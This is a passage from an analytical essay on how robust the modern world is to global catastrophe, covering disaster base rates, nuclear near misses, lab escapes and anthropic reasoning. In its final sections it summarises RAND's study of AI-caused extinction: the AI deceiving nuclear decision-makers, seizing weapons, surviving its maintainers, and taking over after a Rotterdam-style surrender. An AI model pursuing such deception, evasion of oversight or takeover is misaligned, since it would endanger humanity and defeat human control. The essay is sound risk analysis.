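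Someone who thinks the world is robust could fairly reply that they meant today's world, and that medieval Europe had no antibiotics and no idea what caused the plague. No disaster of any kind, including intended and by-product ones, has killed a tenth of humanity since the industrial revolution, so the record neither refutes nor supports the claim about a modern global catastrophe.

If catastrophe means extinction, no disaster in history comes close to disproving the claim that only active effort could cause one. The Black Death killed around one in ten people worldwide, and Ord points out that even a death rate of 25% to 50% in Europe did not cause a continent-wide collapse. He thinks civilisation would probably get through similar losses worldwide. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series that criticises his estimates of biological risk, draws a similar lesson from past pandemics. But we can't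 learn much about how likely extinction is from disasters that humanity survived.

### How often do large disasters happen?

Steinhardt wanted to know how often disasters had happened in the past, their base rate, as a starting point for forecasts. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He didn't include a separate list of genocides because they often happened during wars he had already counted. He found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters.

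Since 1500, there have been 11 events that killed at least 1% within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. Above that size, Steinhardt found that frequency falls roughly in proportion to the death rate, so an event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. If r is the share of humanity killed:

events per year ≈ 0.02 × (1% / r)

For r = 10%, this gives 0.002 events a year, or one every 500 years. The chance of such an event over 25 years is about 0.002 × 25, or 5%.

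This estimate is probably too high. Steinhardt's list has no event since 1500 that killed a tenth of humanity, so the rate for events that large is extrapolated from smaller ones. Before 1500, the list has two, the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian. But Fabiano estimates that the Plague of Justinian killed between 0.6% and 4.4% of humanity, which leaves only the Black Death, at about 10%, in some two thousand years. One such event in two thousand years would mean a chance of a little over 1% in 25 years. The rate for smaller disasters is also uncertain, because ten of the 17 events on the list killed between 1% and 1.4% of humanity, and a modest cut to the tolls would remove most of them.

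However, older disasters are more likely to be missing from the records, and Steinhardt suspects that this explains much of the apparent rise in catastrophes after 1850. Two statistical tests found no clear sign that the rate changed between 1500 and 1900, but there were so few events that the tests could easily have missed a moderate change.

Steinhardt argues that a disaster can become global either by starting out that way, as a huge eruption might, or by spreading. Pathogens spread by copying themselves. Armies and empires spread because people coordinate to take land, resources or power. Coordination of this kind takes something like active effort, but eruptions and new diseases do not.

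Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters and found that all of them had far smaller tolls than the disasters on this list. So some undirected disasters have killed more than 1% of humanity, but none was a cascading failure of the kind Perrow and Manheim describe. This is some comfort, although we have depended on global technical networks for only a few decades. Steinhardt infers that new technology as such is not a reason to expect catastrophe, and that we should worry about technologies that share features with the causes of past disasters. He includes engineered pathogens, because they copy themselves, and AI systems, because they can be copied and may learn to coordinate. He expects AI to add ten percentage points to his 5% over 25 years, but this is his judgement and doesn't follow from the historical data.

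### A limit on natural extinction

No one can measure how often humans go extinct, but our long survival limits how high the risk from nature could be. If it had been high, we would probably have died out long ago. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

They assume that the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes, μ, has stayed constant. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

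P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

They ask how large μ could be before a record as long as ours became too surprising. If we set the chance of survival to some small value p, and solve for μ, we get:

μ = ln(1/p) / t

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been higher than about one in 87,000 a year, our chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in ten. If it had been higher than one in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been less than one in a million, and "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the risk is almost certainly lower than that. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. If we count the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the first limit falls to one in 870,000 a year.

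The method needs no list of dangers, so it covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of. The result also fits other evidence. Typical mammal species go extinct at rates below these limits, and asteroids more than five kilometres across hit the Earth only about once every six million years. Only survivors can look back, which distorts the record, but in the paper's simplest model of this survivorship bias the limits rise by less than a factor of two.

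The natural disaster that comes closest to being an exception is the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Steinhardt lists it as a possible cause of a 97% fall in the human population. Fabiano finds good genetic evidence that the population outside Africa fell by 40% to 90% at some point, but the fall was spread over hundreds of generations, so it isn't comparable to a death toll. The estimate is also of the effective population, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, which is usually smaller than the number alive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are more sceptical about Toba, noting that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Toba is at best weak evidence that a natural disaster once nearly killed everyone.

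For natural risks, this is the best support so far for the weak form of the claim, but it applies only to extinction. The Black Death happened during those 200,000 years and is compatible with the limit.

The limit also applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. For newer risks, t is much smaller. With p = 0.1, the same formula applied to the roughly 250 years since industry began rules out only an annual risk above about 0.9%, or a 60% chance of extinction per century. For nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 81 years, the limit is 2.8% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so we can learn almost nothing about it from our survival so far.

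Natural diseases fall in between, because modern travel can carry them to people they would once never have reached. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have made extinction from a natural disease at least 14 times more likely for the risk to exceed one in 1,000 per year. So the old record is still some evidence about the risk from disease, though weaker evidence than it is for asteroids.

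### Has the modern world become safer?

Large disasters have become rarer since about 1950. Steinhardt's data for the first half of the twentieth century contain nine famines and five major wars that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity. The second half had one of each. He credits better food production and storage for the decline in famine, and hopes this will last. He thinks American dominance probably reduced wars, but worries that this effect may be fading.

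The decline in famine is probably real, but the absence of any disaster on the scale of the Second World War since 1945 could easily be luck. At Steinhardt's rate of 0.02 a year, we would expect between one and two events that killed 1% of humanity in those 81 years. The chance of seeing none would be about one in five even if nothing had improved.

Low everyday violence is also a poor guide to how bad the worst wars can be. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* calculates that the two world wars, Stalin and Mao killed enough people to offset the long fall in Europe's homicide rate. An earlier version, on GiveWell's blog, judged that large-scale violence had probably not offset all of it. On either view, everyday violence has become less common while the worst violence has become more extreme.

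Modern life both raises and lowers the risk from epidemics. Ord notes that the human population is a thousand times larger than it was for most of our history, which gives new diseases more chances to appear. Farms keep huge numbers of animals in unhealthy conditions close to people, and fast travel spreads infections further. But people are also healthier, doctors have vaccines and treatments, and public health bodies can coordinate a response. Ord can't tell whether these changes have raised or lowered the risk overall. He considers this uncertainty bad news, because we used to have a powerful argument that the risk was tiny.

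COVID-19 supports both sides. It spread around the world within months despite border closures and lockdowns, so the links between countries clearly helped it. Yet by April 2022 it had killed at most about 0.26% of humanity, a far smaller share than the 1918 influenza did. The 1918 toll is disputed. The influenza killed between three and four times as large a share as COVID-19 on Fabiano's preferred figure, and about twenty times as large a share on the highest estimate.

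Medicine explains only part of that difference, because the two viruses weren't equally dangerous to people of the same age. COVID-19 was deadliest for the old, while half of those who died of influenza in 1918 were in their twenties and thirties, according to Gavi. A virus that spread as easily as COVID-19 but killed a much larger share of the people it infected would have tested modern defences harder. It might also have provoked a stronger response, since people tend to take more care when the danger is greater.

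More pandemics like COVID-19 are likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An illustrated history of the world's deadliest epidemics* (2023) puts the risk at about 2% a year and projects that it will triple. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is about 40%, and at 6% it is almost 80%. But to count as a global catastrophe, a pandemic would have to kill nearly forty times the share of humanity that COVID-19 had killed by April 2022.

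## Do near misses show safety or luck?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so most of what we know about the chance of an accidental nuclear war comes from near misses, in which only a few remaining safeguards or chance prevented a disaster. Governments have already built the capacity for such a war, and a misunderstanding could start it without anyone wanting a catastrophe. If that nearly happened several times, the strong form of the claim, that a catastrophe requires someone trying to cause one, looks doubtful. But accounts of some of the best-known near misses have changed as archives opened and witnesses talked, so the strength of this evidence depends on what went wrong each time and what else would have had to fail before a launch.

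### An order on a submarine

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing one of them, B-59, which had to surface that night to recharge its batteries. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, gunfire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, he seems to have believed that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down,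 and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Communication failed. The Americans were trying to track and identify the submarine, but its captain thought they were attacking it. He and his crew were probably in a poor state to judge, since the National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on the Soviet submarines. The blocked stairway was luck, but two safeguards remained in Arkhipov and the torpedo officer, who would still have had to carry out the order.

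The evidence for all this is thin. Arkhipov is the only person who saw the exchange on the tower and spoke about it in public, and in his only talk, in 1997, he avoided discussing his own role or the nuclear torpedo. The men who described the order had not witnessed it, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. But Arkhipov was angry that the story had come out and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence isn't good evidence that nothing happened. He did say that the captain could have dived at once, without learning that the planes were firing past him, and considered himself at war. Even then, one torpedo fired at American warships would not automatically have started a general nuclear war, although the risk was probably as high that day as it has ever been.

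### Machines that reported an attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Staff had been testing software that simulated an attack, and its output reached the live warning display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president. The main remaining safeguard was to check the satellites and radars directly, and they had detected nothing. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, it took NORAD eight minutes from the first test data to become confident that no attack was under way.

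It is unclear how far up the chain of command this alarm went. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive links the call to the November alarm, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. That day, a different fault, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip, changed some of the zeros to 2s in a routine message that reported the number of Soviet missiles launched. Bomber crews started their engines, and again the sensors showed no missiles.

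Soviet satellites produced a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, when they signalled the launch of five American missiles. The software had probably misread sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rising rockets. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false. According to Physics Today, he did so because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The alarm came at a bad time, because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

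Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, made a brave and correct decision, but he could not launch anything himself, and several command centres stood between him and anyone who could. The historian Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) that the General Staff accepted his conclusion straightaway, which suggests that its officers did not expect an attack.

If Soviet commanders had believed the 1983 false alarm, their response would have depended on Soviet launch policy, and the evidence about that policy conflicts. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before firing back. If this was also true in 1983, a false alarm could not have caused a war by itself, because no explosions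 would have followed. But a CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) attributes to the Soviet Union a doctrine of launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. The CIA inferred this doctrine partly from secret Warsaw Pact writings, and commanders might not have been able or willing to follow it.

Podvig was talking about a later scare, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile that could explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice didn't reach the radar operators. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases.

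President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official later called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig rates the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. They had reasons to do so, because the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak and the services that ran the warning system were trying to stop the missile forces from taking it over.

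### Did a NATO exercise nearly start a war?

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. No equipment failed this time, but there may have been a danger that Soviet leaders would think the exercise was cover for a real attack and strike first. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared an attack under cover of the exercise.

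Some evidence supports him. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw this and advised against raising the American alert in response. In 1989 he wrote that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive also cites a February 1984 analysis in which the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for an attack.

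Miles used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact and found little sign of fear among senior leaders. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. The Politburo discussed domestic matters at its next meeting. Several people who would have had to know about a war scare, including Mikhail Gorbachev, said the exercise never came to their attention.

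Miles has the better case about the Soviet leadership, although the KGB's own archives remain mostly closed. Perroots worried about a different route to war, in which each air force answers the other's alert until a commander feels forced to act. Two senior CIA officials called the episode "worrisome" and accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended an American alert, which could have escalated seriously. Able Archer was therefore probably a near miss only in the sense that one sensible decision kept a small problem from growing.

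### Escaped viruses and a solar storm

Some safeguard held in all these nuclear cases, but in 1977 the safeguards against a human-caused pandemic failed completely, and the harm was limited because the virus was mild. A strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they circulate, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it had almost certainly spent the intervening years in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a vaccine trial that went wrong, and nobody has established which. Most people over about 25 had been exposed to similar viruses and had some immunity. A commonly cited estimate is 700,000 deaths, or less than 0.02% of the world's population.

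Human activity caused a pandemic that no one contained, though nobody is known to have meant any harm. A virus to which nobody was immune could presumably have spread just as far.

Other escapes have stopped much sooner. David Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis, and Gregory Lewis collected 71 incidents of accidental or deliberate exposure to dangerous pathogens for *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975–2016* (2021). In the best-known accidents of that period, either public health measures or the pathogen's limited ability to spread between people contained the damage. In 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died, but quarantine and vaccination kept it from spreading beyond her mother. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work, and nine people fell ill before health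 officials traced and isolated their contacts. Anthrax spores that leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, but anthrax almost never spreads from person to person.

When a laboratory's own precautions fail, the outcome depends on how well the pathogen spreads and how quickly outsiders respond. The response worked for smallpox and SARS, which is some evidence of robustness. The evidence is weaker for pathogens that spread as easily as influenza, because the response had no real chance of containing it in 1977. We also can't infer from these incidents how often escapes happen, because the Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on bad meat for more than a decade, and laboratories have obvious reasons to keep smaller accidents quiet.

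Only chance prevented damage from a solar eruption in July 2012. On the 23rd, the Sun ejected a huge cloud of magnetised gas at more than 2,000 kilometres per second. The cloud crossed the Earth's orbit but missed the Earth, and hit a spacecraft that could measure it. Daniel Baker and colleagues calculated in 2013 that it would have hit the Earth if the eruption had happened about a week earlier. The resulting magnetic storm could have been at least as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, the usual benchmark for an extreme storm.

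A storm like that drives currents through long power lines and can damage transformers across a continent at once. This would be a common-cause failure, because the storm would also affect the spare lines and transformers. A weaker storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. In 2013, a report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a storm as strong as the Carrington Event could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years. That would be terrible, but far short of killing a tenth of humanity, and grid operators would have most of a day's warning to protect their equipment. The storm is therefore better evidence that a large shock can easily happen without an enemy than that such a shock would be a global catastrophe.

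### The argument over luck

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the classic case for luck in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to American nuclear forces. In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported a real missile heading for Florida. Simulated data also caused the NORAD alarm of 1979. Sagan argues that organisations learn badly from such events because officials would rather blame a cheap chip or a careless operator than admit that they designed the system poorly. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter to expect more of them, but assured him that the people who checked the data left "no chance" of an irreversible step.

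Sagan also stresses timing. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of those alarms, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the sensors might have seemed to confirm the attack, or nervous officials might have sent up the bombers. To illustrate with invented figures, if serious false alarms happened once a year and severe crises took up 1% of the time, the two would coincide by chance about once a century. Alarms may well be more common in a crisis, though, because forces are moving in unusual ways.

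Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous, because officials who credit their skill for a lucky outcome have little reason to change their behavior. He also contributed to a 2014 report for Chatham House, a London policy institute, which found that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. If so, formal safeguards deserve less credit than they get, because officers who followed protocol might not have prevented disaster.

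Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and came to the opposite conclusion. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and the incidents had not come close to war. The false alarms support him, because each time, people checked the warning against a second source, which showed nothing. A check that works repeatedly is hard to dismiss as luck, especially as engineers built separate sensors for this purpose. It also makes sense that people would doubt an alarm that would require them to start a nuclear war, as Petrov did when five missiles seemed too few for a real attack.

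If control of nuclear weapons were fragile, we might also expect smaller failures by now, such as an accidental nuclear explosion or a single unauthorised launch. Neither has happened in about eighty years. India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan in 2022, which shows that one nuclear power can fire a missile into another by mistake, but Pakistan did not retaliate. Gavin (2020) adds in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis, despite many international crises and wars involving nuclear states.

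Tertrais seems right about false alarms in peacetime. They were frequent, but they went through several layers of checking, and later research has mostly made them look less dangerous. Sagan and Pelopidas are more convincing about crises, where tired people with incomplete information have weapons at hand and believe that fighting may already have started. The crew of B-59 had no second sensor to consult, and the check on them was Arkhipov, who happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the other three.

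### What can ten near misses tell us?

Suppose there have been ten nuclear near misses since 1945, and that each had the same unknown chance of ending in war. Suppose also that, before looking at the record, we consider every value of that chance from 0 to 100% equally plausible. This is a uniform prior. After n near misses and no war, Bayes' rule gives:

mean chance of war per near miss = 1 / (n + 2)

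95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

For n = 10, the mean chance that a near miss leads to war is 1 in 12, or about 8%, and the upper bound is about 24%. There have been ten near misses in 81 years, or roughly one every eight years, so the mean implies about a 1% chance of war each year and the upper bound about 3%. At the mean rate, the chance of war over a century would be about 65% if nothing changed.

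It is natural to object that we have the wrong number of near misses. If most of the ten were never close to war, we should count only the serious ones, and if governments have kept others secret, we should count more. Surprisingly, this makes little difference:

| Near misses in 81 years | Mean chance of war in each | Average gap | Chance of war per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 5 | 27 years | 0.7% |
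| 10 | 1 in 12 | 8 years | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1 in 22 | 4 years | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1 in 52 | 1.6 years | 1.2% |

Each near miss that ended peacefully makes near misses look more common but less dangerous. These effects almost cancel, so the number of near misses barely changes the estimated risk of nuclear war. As that number grows, the estimate approaches 1 in 81 a year, which depends only on how long we have gone without a nuclear war.

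How much we can learn from a near miss depends on how close it came to disaster. Hellman compares the years without a nuclear war to a run of coin tosses that all came up tails. If every toss landed flat at once, the coin is probably weighted towards tails, but if one teetered on its edge first, we should be less confident of that. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was like the toss that teetered. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, and the Americans didn't know at the time what had happened on the Soviet submarine B-59.

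Suppose that, instead of using a uniform prior, we give the Cuban crisis a one in three chance of ending in war and nine other cases a chance of one in 1,000 each. That adds up to 0.34 expected wars in 81 years, or about 0.4% a year. If Kennedy was far too gloomy and the real chance in 1962 was one in 100, the rate falls to about 0.02% a year. Nearly all the difference between optimistic and pessimistic estimates comes from the Cuban crisis, and the other nine cases hardly affect it unless they were much more dangerous than they now appear.

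Gaps in the record also matter more for serious crises than for false alarms. Bennett points out that secrecy leaves the known close calls biased as well as incomplete, and that there have presumably been more than we know of. New ones keep turning up. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost forty years. New documents in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describe an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a missile from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. A hundred more alarms like that one, each with a risk of one in 1,000, would add about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, while one more hidden crisis as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was would add 0.4.

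These figures average over the whole period since 1945, so they are a poor guide to the future if the danger has changed. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis, and NORAD did not launch fighters during the June 1980 alarms as it had the previous November. But more countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1962. "War" in this calculation could also mean anything from one torpedo to a full exchange, with very different effects.

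### Histories that nobody survived

The absence of disaster may be poor evidence of safety for a more basic reason. If a past war or asteroid had killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it, so everyone who looks back sees a history without extinction, however high the risk was. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way we get our evidence filters out some possibilities.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the consequences in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose that a disaster had a probability P of happening at some time in the past, and that, if it happened, it would have prevented us from existing with probability Q. Then:

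P(disaster happened, given that we exist) = P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is 47%, so the historical record understates the risk only slightly. If Q is 90%, the result is 9%. If Q is 100%, it is zero, and the record contains no such disasters even though each had a 50% chance of happening. The deadlier the disaster, the more the record understates its risk. The "shadow" is the missing part of the record, and it should be greatest for recent disasters, which would have left the least time for intelligent life to recover or evolve again.

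The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that we could never discover an extinction in our own past. Studying only surviving companies would bias an estimate of how often companies fail, but Thomas denies that our estimates of extinction risk are biased in the same way. He argues that our existence is itself evidence that the risk was low. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss.

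If the annual risk of extinction since 1945 had been 5%, our chance of surviving 81 years would have been 1.6%. If it had been 0.1%, our chance would have been 92%. Our survival therefore favours the lower figure by almost sixty to one. Someone who takes our survival as given, because we could not have observed anything else, would learn nothing from it about the risk. Thomas has the better argument for counting it as evidence, since ignoring a relevant fact needs a reason, and our inability to observe the alternative doesn't seem to be one. The upper limit on natural extinction risk drawn from 200,000 years of human survival also depends on his being at least roughly right. Even on his view, 81 years of survival can rule out only extreme risks.

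The dispute matters much less for disasters that leave survivors. If a nuclear war had a prior probability of 50% and a 1% chance of leaving no survivors, taking our existence into account would lower the probability of war only to 49.7%. Most histories with a nuclear war would still contain people who knew about it, so the fact that we haven't seen one is ordinary evidence, and the anthropic shadow gives us no reason to discount it.

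Even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow argument can learn from near misses, because people survive those whether the underlying risk is high or low. If nuclear weapons had been extremely dangerous and we had survived by luck, we would expect the archives to contain many escapes as narrow as the one on B-59 seems to have been. Historians have found few so far, and have concluded that several incidents were less close than they once seemed, although many of the Russian files that could change this are still closed.

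## How hard is it to kill everyone, or to end civilisation for good?

If the captain of B-59 had fired his torpedo in 1962 and a nuclear war had followed, someone who thinks the world is robust could still say that humanity would have survived and eventually rebuilt. The evidence that some people would survive even the worst disasters is much stronger than the evidence that they or their descendants would recover what was lost.

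### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count disasters that left survivors.

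They looked at nuclear war first. If an AI somehow launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in nine countries, some people would probably still survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with fallout. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn.

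The report also covers ways AI might cause a nuclear war. Governments might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND thought that strict safeguards rule out these scenarios "at present", but that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions.

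The conclusion about survivors assumes arsenals of today's size. Another RAND researcher, Dr Geist, told The Debrief that existing weapons could probably not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might, if it really wanted to. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, so arsenals can be larger than they are now.

RAND took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it infected. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. RAND could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario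 and did not rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The third scenario was deliberately overheating the planet. Vermeer's team thought that people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis. However, they thought it was unclear what AI would contribute, and anyone attempting it would have to run a huge chemical industry without international monitors noticing.

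### Why RAND thinks extinction needs intent

The report lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep working after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

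The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that today's AI could not cause humanity to lose control. It would first have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. However, Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

The aim is the most important item on the list for the claim that only active effort could cause a catastrophe. RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of its three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it, and that even then the obstacles were large. This is close to what the commenter wrote to Christiano in 2023. The last survivors would be the hardest people to reach, so killing them would probably take repeated attempts that adapted to where they had gone. After a war or an accident, nobody would have a reason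 to keep pursuing survivors unless they were aiming for extinction.

That is a good argument for the weak form of the claim, that nature, accidents and cascading failures are very unlikely to kill everyone. For extinction, it also supports part of the strong form, because a government that only wants to win a war has no reason to hunt down survivors in neutral countries. But it is an inference from three scenarios, and it does not cover a process that reaches everyone without further human effort, such as a change in the whole atmosphere. RAND rules out an accidental change of this kind because production on the necessary scale would have to be hidden from observers. This seems right for the gases we know about, since governments would presumably stop a manufacturer they could see, but it is less convincing for a substance whose effects nobody understood until too late.

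The report also describes a route to extinction that nobody has to intend. By its account, the much smaller population left after a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people had survived to sustain the species. A war fought for ordinary reasons could cause the collapse, and an eruption or a drought could then kill the survivors. RAND presumably meant that nobody could cause extinction in one blow without intending to, which is narrower than its stated conclusion.

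### Does RAND underrate advanced AI?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the report gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, so their failure to think of an easy method is weak evidence that none exists.

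The Observatory also objects that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population of some nine million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could kill the rest later, using any method and taking as long as it wanted.

One commenter replied that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction and was not trying to reassure anyone about the horrors of nuclear war. The commenter also asked for a concrete example of a better strategy, and doubted that even a superhuman system would have unlimited tools for killing people. But the commenter thought RAND had been too optimistic in its pathogen scenario, where it assumed that robots would need much more development than they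 probably do.

The reply about scope is fair, but it doesn't justify Vermeer's broader conclusion that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all. The Observatory is right that a study of direct killing alone will understate the danger if taking control is much easier than killing everyone directly and makes killing everyone easy afterwards.

However, this report's question excludes AI takeover. The Rotterdam argument is about how an AI could gain control, so it has little bearing on how robust the world is against everything else. The objection about unknown methods still matters, since people could use a method that an AI had found for them. But nobody can assess a method that nobody has described, and a critic who relies on one should accept a good deal of uncertainty too.

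A bigger limitation here is that RAND showed several terrible disasters would probably leave survivors, but chose not to estimate how many people they would kill or whether civilisation would continue. The strong form of the claim also rules out permanent ruin as a by-product of war, so it depends on both the death toll and whether civilisation would continue.

### Nuclear winter

Most deaths from a large nuclear war might occur in countries that no missile hit, because of nuclear winter. Burning cities produce soot. If the fires are hot enough, the soot can rise into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, and block part of the sunlight for years. The surface then cools, growing seasons shorten and harvests fail.

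Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They put the soot from six possible wars into a climate model and used the changes in weather to calculate how much food farms and fisheries would produce. They worked out how many people each country could feed if international trade in food stopped. They assumed the people with food would get enough to live on, and the rest would die by the end of the second year.

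The results depend heavily on the amount of soot. Five million tonnes from a limited war between India and Pakistan would cut the calories from the world's crops by about 7% and leave some 255 million people without food. A larger war between the same two countries could kill more than two billion. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would cut crop calories by about 90% within a few years and could kill more than five billion people.

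The smallest of these famines would kill about 3% of today's population, so it would not count as a global catastrophe in the sense used here. The larger ones clearly would, and they would be by-product catastrophes.

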